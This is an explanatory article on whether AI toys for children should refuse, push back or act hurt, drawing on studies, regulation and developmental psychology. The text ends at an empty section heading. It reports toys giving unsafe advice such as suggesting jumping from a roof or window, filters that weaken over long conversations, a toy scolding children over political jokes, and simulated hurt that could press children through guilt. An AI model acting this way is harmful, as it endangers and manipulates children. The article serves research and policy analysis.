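# Designing conversational AI for children that can refuse, push back or show discomfort

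## AI toys, and the ways one can resist a child

An AI toy is a physical toy that holds open-ended spoken conversations using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate replies, like the one behind ChatGPT. Most are plush animals or small robots with a microphone and a speaker inside. Manufacturers sold an estimated 22 million toys with some form of AI in 2025, according to *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026). AI toys tend to answer nearly everything, including a child's insults, in the same warm tone. Unlike makers of ordinary dolls, their designers therefore have to decide whether and how a toy should decline, disagree or appear to mind.

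New York's five-year ban on chatbot toys starts on 22 February 2027. The law distinguishes conversational companions from toys that play recorded lines (GeekRadar, *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February*, 2026). A new California law will pause sales of these toys to children under 16 (Belsky, *When a toy becomes a friend*, 2026), and Amazon has unlisted most AI chatbot toys (LAist, *Amazon unlists most AI chatbot toys over child safety concerns*, 2026).

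### One exchange, step by step

Curio, a Silicon Valley toy company, describes on its website how its toys record what a child says. When the child shakes the toy or presses a button, a green light comes on and a microphone starts recording. When the child stops talking, the toy encrypts the recording and sends it over Wi-Fi to the company's servers.

Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text, and any mistakes it makes carry through to the toy's reply. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested a robot called Miko 3, which misheard "Hey Miko, dance" as "CS GO dance" and described a taunting move from a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. A toy designed to object to insults will therefore sometimes object to things the child never said.

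The text then goes to the language model along with the system prompt, the maker's standing instructions for the toy's character and rules. A system prompt might tell the model to play a cheerful rocket, keep answers short and refer questions about medicine to a grown-up. Curio also lets parents add instructions, such as to talk more about dinosaurs. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 76 children aged 7 to 9 describe a toy they owned, with questions such as "What is your toy's job or special purpose?", and gave the answers to a language model as character instructions. Such instructions influence the replies but don't fully determine them. The model may add traits that nobody specified, or lose ones that a child expected to last. Its replies are also partly random, so the same question can get a different answer the next time, as Murray and colleagues noticed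 in their tests.

A safety filter can block or replace unsuitable input before it reaches the model, or unsuitable output before it reaches the child. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) attributes gaps in these filters to developers training the models on adult material from the internet and adding the layers for children afterwards. Its testers rated 27% of the outputs they collected from three toys as inappropriate for children, but they were deliberately probing sensitive topics, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary play. PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, and the filters of two became less reliable as the conversations continued, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

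Finally, the toy plays the reply in a synthetic voice. If all goes well, the child waits no longer than they would for a person to answer.

### From recorded lines to generated speech

Thomas Edison wrote in 1877 that his phonograph could make dolls speak, and for more than a century afterwards talking toys played what their makers had recorded. Chatty Cathy, which Mattel released in 1959, had 11 phrases, including "I love you". *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child* (Vlahos, 2015) traces this history up to Hello Barbie, a doll that Mattel developed with the company ToyTalk and released in 2015.

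Hello Barbie chose its replies from a list of more than 8,000 lines, all written in advance and voiced by an actor. A child held down the doll's belt buckle and talked. Communications of the ACM reported at the time that software on ToyTalk's servers matched the child's words against a library, picked a response and sent it back about half a second after the child had finished. For each question the doll could ask, the writers listed the answers they expected. If the doll asked "How are you?", then "good" or "fine" led to "Great! Me, too", and a negative word led to "I'm sorry to hear that". When nothing matched, the doll used an all-purpose line such as "Really? No way!" It would presumably have responded the same way to an insult that the writers had not foreseen.

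The method was laborious and the conversations were narrow, but a person had approved every sentence. A writer had decided, for example, that a child who mentioned bullying would hear that this was something to discuss with a grown-up. Mattel could also remove a sentence. After its Teen Talk Barbie caused protests in 1992 by saying "Math class is tough", the company deleted the line from the chip.

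If an AI toy answers an insult badly, the maker has no single line to delete, but can rewrite the system prompt, adjust the filter or change to another model. Somebody then has to check whether the new version behaves better across a range of phrasings that nobody wrote down beforehand. The designer decides how the toy tends to respond, and it will sometimes respond differently.

### Who makes AI toys, and for whom

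Curio markets Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the chatbot of the same name, for ages 3 to 12. Miko lists Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a face on a screen, for ages 5 to 10. FoloToy, which ships from China, states no age range for its teddy bear Kumma. Murray and colleagues bought all three and found that Kumma ran by default on an OpenAI model, although OpenAI does not permit children under 13 to use its models directly.

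Makers market these products mainly as friends and as an alternative to screens. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that Curio advertises its toy Grem as a source of "endless conversation" and that another maker, Bondu, invites parents to "say goodbye to screens". On Curio's product page, the toy Gabbo introduces itself as "your bright-eyed robot buddy". Parents seem less keen than the makers on toys as companions. In a Common Sense Media poll, 22% wanted an AI toy to serve as a companion and 56% explicitly did not.

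Common Sense Media objects that AI toys are always agreeable and never too busy to play, which no human friend can match. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* similarly compares the toys with the three- and four-year-olds a child meets at school, who comply less readily. Both arguments rest on general knowledge of child development rather than on studies that followed children who own AI toys.

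### Four forms of resistance and three grounds for it

A toy can do something other than go along with the child in four ways, and they can occur together.

Refusal means the system declines to do or discuss what the child asks. Miko 3 often refuses by saying "I think a grown-up could help explain it better". Pushback means the system disagrees with, corrects or questions what the child says or does. Several of the toys that Common Sense Media tested pushed back against crude stereotypes, beginning their replies with phrases such as "That's not true".

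A display of discomfort is words, sounds or movements that make the system seem hurt, sad, afraid or annoyed, whether or not it feels anything. It doesn't require speech. The Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped virtual pet of the 1990s, appeared sick on its screen if its owner neglected it. Noel Sharkey, a professor who studies the ethics of robotics, told Vlahos that his daughter, then about 8, became so worried about it dying that the family had to separate her from it.

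Withdrawal means the system goes quiet, pauses or ends the exchange in response to how it is treated. A Curio toy leaves its listening mode after ten minutes without use, but this is not withdrawal because it does not depend on how the child treated the toy.

One reason for an AI toy to resist a child is the child's safety. Common Sense Media's testers, using an account set to age 8, told Miko 3 that they liked jumping from a bunk bed and asked where else they could jump from. Its suggestions included "your roof, or a window". Hardly anyone would defend that answer, and disagreement about safety is mostly about where to set the limits and how to word them.

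A toy may also resist a child for the sake of truth or fairness. A child may insist that people kept dinosaurs as pets, cheat at a guessing game, or say something cruel about a classmate. If the toy went along, the child would be misinformed or someone else would be wronged. This reason for resisting is more open to argument, because families disagree about what is true and fair, and because a toy that corrects everything would be unpleasant to play with.

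The most disputed case is a toy objecting to how the child treats it. When a child calls a toy stupid, no classmate is hurt and, as far as anyone has shown, neither is the toy. The reason for objecting therefore has to concern the child, such as the habits the child may be forming. An objection on the toy's own behalf also easily suggests that the toy has feelings to protect, which may mislead the child it was supposed to help.

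Some resistance fits none of these grounds. Spichak describes toys by Miiloo that run on a Chinese language model and reprimand children who ask why Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh: "Your statement is extremely inappropriate and disrespectful." A toy that can scold children will scold them over whatever its makers, or the developers of the underlying model, have trained or instructed it to protect, so it is worth asking whose interest any objection serves.

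### What children make of a talking object

Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities, such as feelings and intentions, to things that are not human. Adults do it too, but children do it readily and do not always stop when someone explains how the thing works. In a 2001 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the psychologist Sherry Turkle and two roboticists, Cynthia Breazeal and Brian Scassellati, let children meet a pair of robots. Unlike AI toys, which speak fluently, these robots could not converse and used only eye contact, gestures and facial expressions. Vlahos reports that most of the children afterwards believed the robots could feel, care about them and make friends, even though the researchers had shown them how the robots worked and let them take the controls.

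How a child interprets a toy's objection also depends on what the child understands about minds. Three rough age bands, drawn from research on how children understand people, are useful here. Individual children vary a good deal, and the change from one band to the next is gradual.

Children of about 3 to 5 are still learning that other people can hold false beliefs, which most come to understand at around four or five. Common Sense Media judges that children of 5 and under cannot reliably tell AI from a real person, and advises against all AI toys for them. A young child may take "I'm sad" from a teddy bear as fact. Children this age also pretend eagerly. A 2026 University of Cambridge study, which Spichak describes, observed 14 young children with the toy Gabbo. When one child told the toy it was time to go to sleep, it accurately replied that it did not sleep, which spoiled the game.

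From about ages 6 to 8, children increasingly understand that people can hide a feeling or say something they do not mean, and they can follow what one person thinks another person thinks. Many can explain that a toy is a machine but may still feel sorry for it.

Between ages 9 and 12, children get better at recognizing sarcasm, tactless remarks and hidden motives, including a seller's. An older child may well ask why a company would want its toy to sound sad. Common Sense Media urges caution for ages 6 to 12 as a single group, and warns that a child who understands what AI is can still come to depend on it emotionally.

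### One insult, five replies

A seven-year-old might tell a plush toy that it is dumb and is going to be thrown in the ocean. The child may be joking, experimenting or making a fair complaint about a toy that has misheard three questions in a row. Adversarial play, in which a child teases, insults, threatens or punishes the toy, is often an attempt to see what it will do. The toy could respond in at least five ways.

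| Reply | Possible wording | What the child can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful deflection | "The ocean! I love adventures. Want to hear a fish joke?" | The insult had no effect, or the toy did not understand it. |
| Apology | "I'm sorry. I'll try to do better." | The toy is at fault, and insulting it brings deference. |
| Plain rule | "No name-calling in our games. Did I get something wrong?" | Name-calling is out of bounds, but a complaint is welcome. |
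| Show of hurt | "Ouch. That makes me really sad." | The words have injured someone. |
| Silence | None, for a minute or so | Something has stopped, for reasons the child must guess. |

Existing products respond to insults with something close to deflection and apology. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found this in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, when they watched children insult Curio's toys. Deflection doesn't falsely claim that the toy is hurt, and it keeps the joke going if the child was joking. But a child who was testing the toy learns only that this insult was too weak, and may try a stronger one. An apology is reasonable when the toy has misheard, but it answers the complaint and the insult together, as though both were deserved.

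The plain rule is a form of pushback that keeps the two apart and involves no claim about what the toy feels. Its weakness is the toy's lack of authority. A seven-year-old can reply that toys do not make the rules, so the designer needs to have a reason ready that a child would accept.

Acting hurt is the reply most likely to get a reaction from a child, and the reaction will vary with age. A four-year-old may believe the toy and be upset, a seven-year-old may half believe it, and an eleven-year-old may repeat the remark to hear the response again. In each case the toy has expressed hurt that, as far as anyone knows, it did not feel.

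Silence is a form of withdrawal that works badly in a plush toy, because the toy has no face to turn away and its silence sounds the same as a lost connection. One of the four toys that Murray and colleagues bought could not stay online long enough to be tested. If the pause is meant as an answer, the toy has to announce it first, with something like "I'm going to stop for a minute", which makes it a spoken objection followed by a pause.

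## Deciding whether a toy should object to how it is treated

The study most directly relevant to this decision is small. In October 2025, Dangol and colleagues, mainly at the University of Washington, gave three of Curio's toys to eight children aged 6 to 11 and recorded how they played. The children teased the toys, then insulted them, and one talked of killing his, but none of the toys objected.

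### Eight children and three Curio toys

The children belonged to KidsTeam UW, a group in which children and researchers design technology together, so they already knew the adults and had practice in criticizing products. They met twice, and each session included 45 minutes of activities and a discussion. Each group of two or three shared one toy (Grok, Grem or Gabbo) and played with it as they liked. If the conversation stalled, an adult might suggest asking for a story or a song. The children also completed comic strips that broke off at an awkward moment, such as when a toy revealed a child's secret to the family. The researchers collected about 262 minutes of video, the children's drawings and the conversation logs from Curio's app.

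At first the children were friendly and asked the toys their names, birthdays and favourite foods. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, a girl the researchers call Ivy hugged it. The teasing began as tests of how clever the toys were. Joon asked for "5.2 sixtillion to the power of 5" and cheered when the toy could not follow. Elias said he was smarter than his toy, which agreed that he was "really smart", and he called it fake. He and his partner asked whether it had chocolate on its face, and it replied, "my favorite candy is you". When Elias told it that he was in college and it was in pre-K, it suggested having some fun in pre-K.

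Other children called the toys "ugly" and "dumb", and Ivy joked about throwing one in the ocean or sending it to the dump. The toys stayed friendly and often apologized. Logan accused his toy of being evil. When it denied this, he asked whether an evil person would say the same, and it answered, "You got me there." Joon repeatedly said he wanted to kill Grok. The toy misheard this as "killing rocks", gave some unrelated information and kept trying to play.

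Dangol and colleagues infer that the children learned from these replies that meanness had few consequences, and that this often led them to go further. They point out that a person treated this way would have argued back or walked away. They therefore ask how designers might make toys that "set boundaries, express resistance, or signal discomfort", but they don't answer the question. Elsewhere in the paper, they warn that warm, emotional replies from a cuddly toy suggest a two-way relationship that the toy cannot sustain. Dangol also told the University of Washington that such toys "could manipulate the kids into attachment". A toy that sounded hurt would seem even more like a partner in a relationship, so designing toys to signal discomfort could easily make the attachment problem worse.

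### Other explanations for the escalation

None of the toys in the study objected to how children treated them. An objection might have calmed the children down, but it might also have encouraged them to repeat whatever provoked it, because some of them wanted a reaction. They asked the toys to "get mad" and wanted to put them in timeout. Elias said afterwards that he wished the toys would laugh or react when he tickled their toes.

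Frustration could also explain much of the hostility. The toys missed requests, restarted conversations from the beginning and kept talking when children tried to stop them. Nina banged one on the head while ordering it to wake up. In his comic, Joon put Grok in the water as a punishment because it "did not work" and "did not listen". If poor listening was the cause, children would insult a toy less if it understood them better, and might insult it more if it complained about its treatment while still mishearing them.

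The company the children were in may also have affected how they treated the toy. They played in twos and threes and laughed at one another's jokes, near adults who had invited them to explore. A child alone in a bedroom has no audience and might insult the toy less, or say worse things. Dangol and colleagues describe selected episodes and do not count how often a friendly reply preceded a harsher insult. They present their findings as a basis for further ideas and note that play may change as children get used to a toy. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to give children equally competent toys that differed only in how they answered an insult.

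Curio tells parents about the same study in *The Truth About AI Toys and Emotional Attachment*. The company describes the children's friendly questions and admits that the replies "weren't always quick or accurate", but it leaves out the insults.

A workshop by Xiao and colleagues, in which children aged 7 to 9 designed characters for their own toys, hints at how children respond when a toy does not give way. The researchers identified 12 episodes in which a toy misunderstood, ignored, refused or otherwise failed to follow a child's request, and the child kept pressing in all of them. One child asked a toy to make them happy and, when it refused, answered, "listen yes you can". The children were using school computers in lessons that encouraged them to test the toys, and the episodes were mostly not about insults. Still, a designer should probably expect children to argue with a toy's first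 objection more often than they accept it.

### What children learn from someone who minds

When a four-year-old grabs a truck from another child, the other child usually yells, cries or goes off to play with someone else. In *Are AI Toys Safe for Children?*, Suskind, a pediatric surgeon who studies early brain development, argues that children develop resilience and emotional control through small frictions like this and the making-up that follows. She worries that children may come to prefer the endless patience of a machine. If she is right, a toy that sometimes objects to how it is treated seems like better preparation for school than one that never does.

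Elliot Turiel, in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), distinguished moral rules from social conventions. Moral rules concern harm, fairness and rights, so hitting is wrong wherever it happens. Conventions, such as addressing a teacher by surname, hold only because a group or an authority has adopted them. Researchers tell the two apart by asking a child whether an act would be all right if there were no rule against it. Judith Smetana's *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules* (1981) found that preschoolers already said this kind of act would still be wrong more often for moral offences than for breaches of convention.

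For *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* (1978), Larry Nucci and Turiel had earlier observed preschoolers at school. When one child hurt another or took something, the children themselves responded, often by pointing to the injury or loss, whereas it was mainly adults who responded to a broken convention. So children seem to learn that an act is harmful partly by seeing and hearing the person it harms. An AI toy that answers an insult with a fish joke gives them no such reaction to learn from.

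Martin Hoffman distinguished three kinds of parental discipline. Parents can assert power, such as through threats or punishment, they can withdraw love, or they can use what he called induction, which means pointing out to a child how their behaviour affected someone else. A parent using induction might say, "He's crying because you knocked down his tower, and he worked hard on it." In Hoffman's account, the child notices the victim's distress and feels some of it, then realizes they caused it. Their sympathy turns into guilt, which moves them to put things right. In *Parent Discipline and the Child's Moral Development* (1967), Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found that middle-class seventh graders whose parents often used induction tended to score higher on several measures of moral development. They found few such links among working-class children, and a correlation cannot show that induction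 caused the higher scores.

"That hurt my feelings" has the grammar of an induction, and so it is tempting to write the line into a system prompt.

### Whether those lessons carry over to a talking toy

The argument from feedback changes when a toy can speak. A doll stays silent when a child insults it, and the child is unlikely to take that silence for approval. An AI toy replies, and if it apologizes when a child calls it stupid, it shows the child that apologizing is how one responds to contempt. Designers therefore have a reason to remove the apology.

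However, removing a toy's apology is much easier to justify than making the toy act hurt. A child can learn something from another child's protest because the other child really minds and may refuse to play tomorrow. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) observe in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships* that a conversational agent can disagree with a child but has no needs or hurt feelings of its own for the child to deal with. They treat the effect on development as an open question. Suskind suspects that something essential would be missing even if an AI perfectly imitated human company, including its imperfections, but she says that nobody has yet run randomized trials of AI toys.

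Under Turiel's distinction, a rule against calling a toy dumb is at most a convention of the household or the game, because the insult injures nobody, as far as anyone knows. A toy that acts wounded presents a breach of that convention as a moral offence. A toy that states a rule ("no name-calling in this game") describes the situation correctly, even if it has little authority to enforce the rule. Nucci also described a personal domain of matters that children consider their own business, such as whom to be friends with. A ten-year-old could reasonably argue that how she talks to her own toy belongs there.

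Children do apply moral rules to how talking toys should behave. When Xiao and colleagues asked children to set limits for their toys, 41 of 71 ruled out rudeness such as bad words or bullying, and 27 ruled out hurting people physically or emotionally. The exercise did not cover whether the children thought they should be civil to the toy in return, though this would be easy to ask.

Hoffman's sequence fails at its first step because the toy has no distress for the child to notice. If the toy acts hurt, a child who believes it will feel real guilt about an injury that did not happen, while one who doesn't will learn that the toy pretends to be hurt when insulted. The toy could instead talk about people, for instance by asking how a friend might take the same remark. This would be honest, though a little preachy if no friend has been mentioned and the child was only being silly.

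### Reasons to let the child be rude

Aggression is an ordinary part of play. Dangol and colleagues acknowledge this, citing earlier research in which children break toys, reverse who has power over whom and pretend to fight as they explore limits and control. In their own sessions, Elias and Owen told a toy that would not stop talking, "Stop. You're arrested." Children spend much of the day obeying adults, which may be why they enjoy having power over a toy.

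Violent pretend play is ordinary, but it is not always harmless. In *"I Got Some Swords and You're Dead!"* (2001), Judy Dunn and Claire Hughes filmed 80 preschoolers playing with a friend. Parents had described half of the 80 as hard to manage. Across the whole sample, children whose pretend play was more violent also behaved more antisocially and, at age six, gave less empathic answers to moral questions. The violent pretending may have been a sign of other difficulties rather than a cause. Either way, a toy cannot tell from the words "I'm going to kill you" alone whether a child is troubled or just playing pirates.

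A child playing with a silent toy makes up both sides of the story. In *AI Under 6*, Franz and Linn value an ordinary teddy bear because it does only what the child needs it to do. It can be a villain, or die horribly and then recover. A talking toy competes with the child for control of the plot. An objection from the toy would interrupt the pirate game, just as Grok's cheerful change of subject to rocks did. The value of pretend aggression is therefore a reason to avoid both replies and to prefer a toy that can play a role when a child offers one.

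Sometimes the part a child gives a toy will include being upset. One child in the workshop run by Xiao and colleagues designed a baby doll that could "play, cry, and be cute". That crying is part of the child's own game, which is very different from a toy starting to cry because its software has classified a sentence as abuse.

The British paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott expected a toy to withstand more. In *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena* (1953) he described the blanket or soft toy that an infant adopts as a special possession, something between the infant's self and the outside world. The object has to survive love, hatred and even pure aggression, and it must never change unless the infant changes it. In *The Use of an Object* (1969) he explained that surviving means, above all, not retaliating. When the baby attacks the mother in fantasy and she is still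 there afterwards, the baby discovers that she exists independently of its feelings about her.

Ivy's hug and her joke about the ocean would not have surprised Winnicott. But an AI toy fits his description badly, because a company can change its voice or its language model overnight. His rule against retaliation also allows limits, since a parent can get through a tantrum without retaliating and still forbid biting. His account counts most heavily against a toy that sulks or goes cold. He drew the theory from clinical work with infants and patients, so it applies only by loose analogy to a nine-year-old who is testing a gadget.

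A more practical objection is that children already have people to correct them. A parent who overhears an insult knows whether the child is joking, has had a miserable day, or was talking to a brother across the room. A toy may not even hear the words correctly; the one that Joon threatened took "Grok" for "rocks". Parental correction is enough when the toy is a silent doll, but an AI toy may spend long periods alone with a child, and it always answers before an adult can. A short, neutral reply that neither apologizes nor protests would at least leave the judgement to the parent.

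### Guilt as a method of control

The most serious objection to a toy that acts hurt comes from research on parents. Brian Barber, in *Parental Psychological Control* (1996), studied parents who manage children by manipulating their feelings, such as by making them feel guilty or withdrawing affection. His questionnaire includes an item about parents who, when their feelings are hurt, stop talking to the child until the child pleases them again. A designer who made a toy show discomfort and then withdraw could reproduce this behavior without intending to.

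Barber found that adolescents who reported more psychological control also tended to report more depression. Bart Soenens and Maarten Vansteenkiste reviewed later research in *A Theoretical Upgrade of the Concept of Parental Psychological Control* (2010) and found that such control was associated with emotional problems and poorer adjustment. Most of this work relies on correlations among adolescents, and parents may become more controlling partly because a child is already struggling. A toy also has far less influence over a child than a parent does, so these findings don't show that a single "ouch" from a teddy bear is harmful.

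The distinction between Hoffman's induction and Barber's guilt induction is still useful to designers. In induction, somebody has actually been hurt and the child can do something about it, whereas in guilt induction a parent uses the child's sense of responsibility to get compliance. A toy's complaint on its own behalf isn't induction, because nobody has been hurt, and it comes close to guilt induction if the child has to cheer the toy up before the game can continue.

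Younger children are the most likely to feel that pressure. Franz and Linn cite research in which young children believed that AI toys have feelings and deserve fair treatment, and adjusted their politeness so that the toy would like them. Someone who favors toys that object could take this as evidence that objections work, but it also means that a four-year-old may be trying to win a product's approval.

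These arguments give a designer good reason to stop a toy from apologizing when it is insulted, and weaker reason to let it state a brief limit without mentioning feelings. They give very little support for having the toy show hurt, least of all with children under about six. The Washington study leaves open whether a brief limit would reduce the insults.

### Keeping the toys away from young children

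Many child-development specialists would say that young children should not have these toys, however well they are designed. In November 2025 the advocacy group Fairplay issued an advisory telling families not to buy AI toys. About 80 experts and 80 organizations supported it, and Sherry Turkle, whose early robot experiment is described above, was one of the signatories. In Fairplay's *AI Toys Unsafe for Kids this Holiday Season, Advisory Warns* (2025), she says that "nothing" will make chatbot products safe for children and that an AI friend does a child "only harm".

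Fairplay's advisory, *5 Reasons Not to Buy AI Toys*, complains that the toys "smooth over conflict and offer canned comfort", but its other complaints make clear that it is not asking for toys that smooth over less. It also objects that the toys exploit young children's trust and blur the line between real and manufactured relationships, and a toy that claims to be hurt blurs that line further. There are no long-term studies of children with AI toys, so Fairplay bases its advice on general developmental research and on harm that chatbots have done to older users. It does not need long-term studies to make the narrower point that if the problem is a toy imitating a friend, having it imitate a friend's feelings too is a poor solution.

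Suskind also tells parents to avoid AI toys for play. She accepts some supervised uses other than play, such as reading practice or conversation practice for autistic children, where the software guides children towards other people. Common Sense Media's warnings, described earlier, are strictest for the youngest children.

A Brookings Institution commentary asked policymakers to regulate how toys respond when children express emotion or confusion, and said that the goal was "not to ban innovation". Brookings' later *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) is blunter, and judges AI toys by the rule that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". A toy that argues about its treatment takes up more than 10% of the play. Shah and Murphy-Reuter, also writing for Brookings, ask for research and for products that send children to a trusted adult. They report a review of more than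 30 policy documents and reports on children and AI, only about 5% of which looked at relationships and attachment.

According to *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* (2026), the Cambridge researchers who observed young children with Gabbo also want tighter regulation, and a safety mark on the box. They found that AI toys misread emotions, which is a problem for any toy that objects, because it first has to work out whether the child is being cruel, joking or upset.

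California's legislators chose a temporary ban on toys containing companion chatbots. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), forbids anyone to make or sell such toys until 1 January 2031. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, justified it by pointing to sexual content, advice on finding knives and matches, addictive features and poor privacy. The bill defines a companion chatbot partly by its human-like features and its ability to sustain a relationship. It exempts stand-alone voice assistants, but only if they sustain no relationship and their output is unlikely to "elicit emotional responses in the user". A smart speaker that acted hurt when a child swore at it could lose that exemption.

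Turkle's objection is permanent, but Padilla's office describes the pause as time to write safety standards. Whoever writes them will have to consider what a toy may do when a child insults it. The ban also does not cover toys that families already own, and their makers can still change remotely how those toys answer.

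## Deciding what a toy may say about its own feelings

A designer who lets a toy protest an insult must also decide whether the toy may give its own feelings as the reason. The harm done by a line like "That hurt my feelings" depends partly on whether children believe it, which psychologists were studying well before toys ran on language models. In their best-known experiment, a robot pleaded with an adult not to shut it in a closet.

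### The robot that objected to the closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) introduced 90 children to Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. Thirty children were aged 9, thirty were 12 and thirty were 15. In this Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controlled the robot while the children thought it was acting by itself. Near the end, the interviewer mentioned another child who suspected that someone at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie, and 81% said that child was wrong.

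Each child spent about 15 minutes with the robot. Robovie shook hands, showed the child an aquarium, talked about its interest in coral and asked for help with a ball that was in its way. It complimented the child's shoes, got the colour wrong and apologized. After a round of the guessing game I Spy, it asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one. During Robovie's turn to guess in the next round, a second experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more.

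Robovie first said this was unfair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered, "You're just a robot. It doesn't matter to you." Robovie said that it did matter and that the remark hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, it said, "I'm scared of being in the closet. It's dark in there," and begged to stay out.

During the protest, only 1% of the children made a minimal remark and 3% said something longer, although 58% looked at the first experimenter. They said much more in the 50-minute interviews that followed.

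| Share of children who said that... | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| they would need to comfort Robovie if it said "I'm sad" | 83% | 93% | 67% | 81% |
| putting Robovie in the closet was wrong | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| stopping Robovie's turn was wrong | 70% | 93% | 57% | 73% |
| Robovie was right to call this unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |

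For comparison, 98% said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, and nobody objected to putting a broom there. The researchers also applied a stricter test, based on Turiel's distinction between morality and convention. Children passed if they said that the act was wrong, that it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and that the reason was fairness or the robot's welfare. Only 31% passed for Robovie, compared with 74% for a person. Few children thought that nobody could own the robot (14%) or sell it (11%).

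The 9- and 12-year-olds did not differ significantly on the researchers' overall scales, but the 15-year-olds credited Robovie with less of a mind and less moral standing. Fourteen of the thirty 15-year-olds fell into a group with moderate to low scores on everything, while most of the others answered much as the younger children did.

Every child heard the protest, so the experiment cannot show how much it contributed to these beliefs. The interviewer asked the children whether Robovie had feelings shortly after it said its feelings were hurt. The hidden operator also gave Robovie better timing than most AI toys have, and the youngest participants were older than many children who own such toys.

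The children's silence is hard to interpret. They were in an unfamiliar laboratory with an adult in charge, and they might have kept quiet for a person too. More than half had also failed to correct Robovie about their shoes, and 37% of those said they wanted to be polite or found the moment awkward. Still, the study doesn't support designers who expect a frightened voice to make children intervene.

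More children agreed with Robovie's complaint about fairness, which did not mention feelings, than with any other view in the table. The comparison is rough, because the interviewer asked children whether they agreed with Robovie's own words, which may have encouraged them to say yes. But the children had been playing the game and could judge for themselves whether Robovie had lost its turn, while they had no way to check whether it was scared.

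### What children believe about other machines

In *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, Shen (2015) had 120 participants, aged 8 to 9 or 14 to 15, meet either RoboMe, a foot-high commercial robot with an iPhone for a face, or the same character on the phone alone. An adult working with her then hit it with a book. Most participants judged this morally wrong, the younger group more often than the older, and many referred to the idea of artificial emotion when explaining why. They objected more often when the character had a body, so a complaint from a plush animal may well carry more weight than the same words from an app.

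Shen also describes an experiment by Nathan Freier in which the insult was more like those AI toys receive. A researcher called an on-screen character stupid for making a poor move in a game. The character replied that the insult had hurt its feelings and that people should treat it with respect. Of the 8- and 9-year-olds who watched, 90% judged the insult a moral violation, though unlike in the Robovie study, they did not have to give a moral reason. Freier's paper, *Children Attribute Moral Standing to a Personified Agent* (2008), also reports a comparison that the Robovie study lacked. Children were more likely to see a moral violation when the character expressed harm and claimed rights than when it did not. A claim of hurt can therefore change how a child judges an insult. But these children were judging an adult's insult, not deciding whether to repeat one of their own.

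Children also disapprove of mistreating machines that never complain. In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) showed 127 children aged 4 to 11 short videos of an Alexa speaker, a Roomba vacuum cleaner and a humanoid robot called Nao, all working normally. The children then answered questions about the machines, scored from 0 to 3. Nao averaged 0.83 and the Roomba 0.35 on whether they could feel things such as pain, fear and hunger. All three machines averaged between 1.84 and 1.95 on how wrong it would be to mistreat them. Scores on both measures fell with age.

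The answers about hitting and yelling also formed a statistical cluster separate from the answers about feelings. Some children evidently had other reasons not to hit or yell. Duke University's account of the study quotes a 10-year-old who feared that loud yelling might break the microphone sensors, and another who thought the robot would "feel really sad". The first child would not need to hear about feelings to accept a rule against yelling.

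Many children are unsure whether a talking device has feelings. Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, surveyed 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two Scottish schools in fairly well-off areas. Asked whether their smart speaker had feelings, 28% said yes, 35% no and 37% maybe. Half were unsure whether it could be offended. Andries and Robertson also interviewed 28 children, some as young as 6, and a few thought Alexa was sulking when it went silent after someone shouted at it. Some children may therefore think a toy is hurt when it goes silent, even if its script contains no emotional words.

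A machine that seems to act on its own encourages these beliefs. The thesis *Children's psychological and moral attributions to a humanoid robot* reports experiments in which children attributed more psychological properties to a robot that appeared to move by itself than to one that an adult seemed to steer through a cable. Five-year-olds did so more than 7-year-olds. An AI toy that complains without being prompted gives children a similar sign of independence.

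So far, studies of language models offer less evidence about feelings. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of 35 studies, reports that children show "dual consciousness" about chatbots and explain breakdowns in conversation in human terms. "Dual consciousness" seems to fit a girl of about 7 in the Scottish interviews, who said that Alexa "doesn't really have feelings" but also suggested that it answer rudeness with "That's offensive to things like me".

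In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), researchers recorded children's brain activity as the children made up stories with a chatbot, with a parent and with both, then asked them what they believed about the chatbot. Children who believed more strongly that the chatbot could perceive things tended to show more activity in a frontal brain region involved in thinking about other minds, and to feel more uneasy. This is a correlation, and it concerns belief in the chatbot's perception, not its feelings, but it suggests that seeming more like a person doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more comforting.

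The best recent evidence on toys comes from what children ask them. In the workshop where children designed characters for their own toys, Xiao and colleagues found that 24 of 68 children tested the toy's feelings towards them, with questions such as "Do you like me?" and "Do you trust me?" One child asked a toy whether it loved them, then whether it loved Katie, then Ava. When children said things like "I love you" and "I don't like you", the toys' replies ranged from returned affection to apology, resistance and rejection. These replies show that if a maker doesn't decide what a toy says about its feelings, the language model will make something up. It is unclear from the logs whether the children believed the answers.

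### Whether simulated hurt deceives a child

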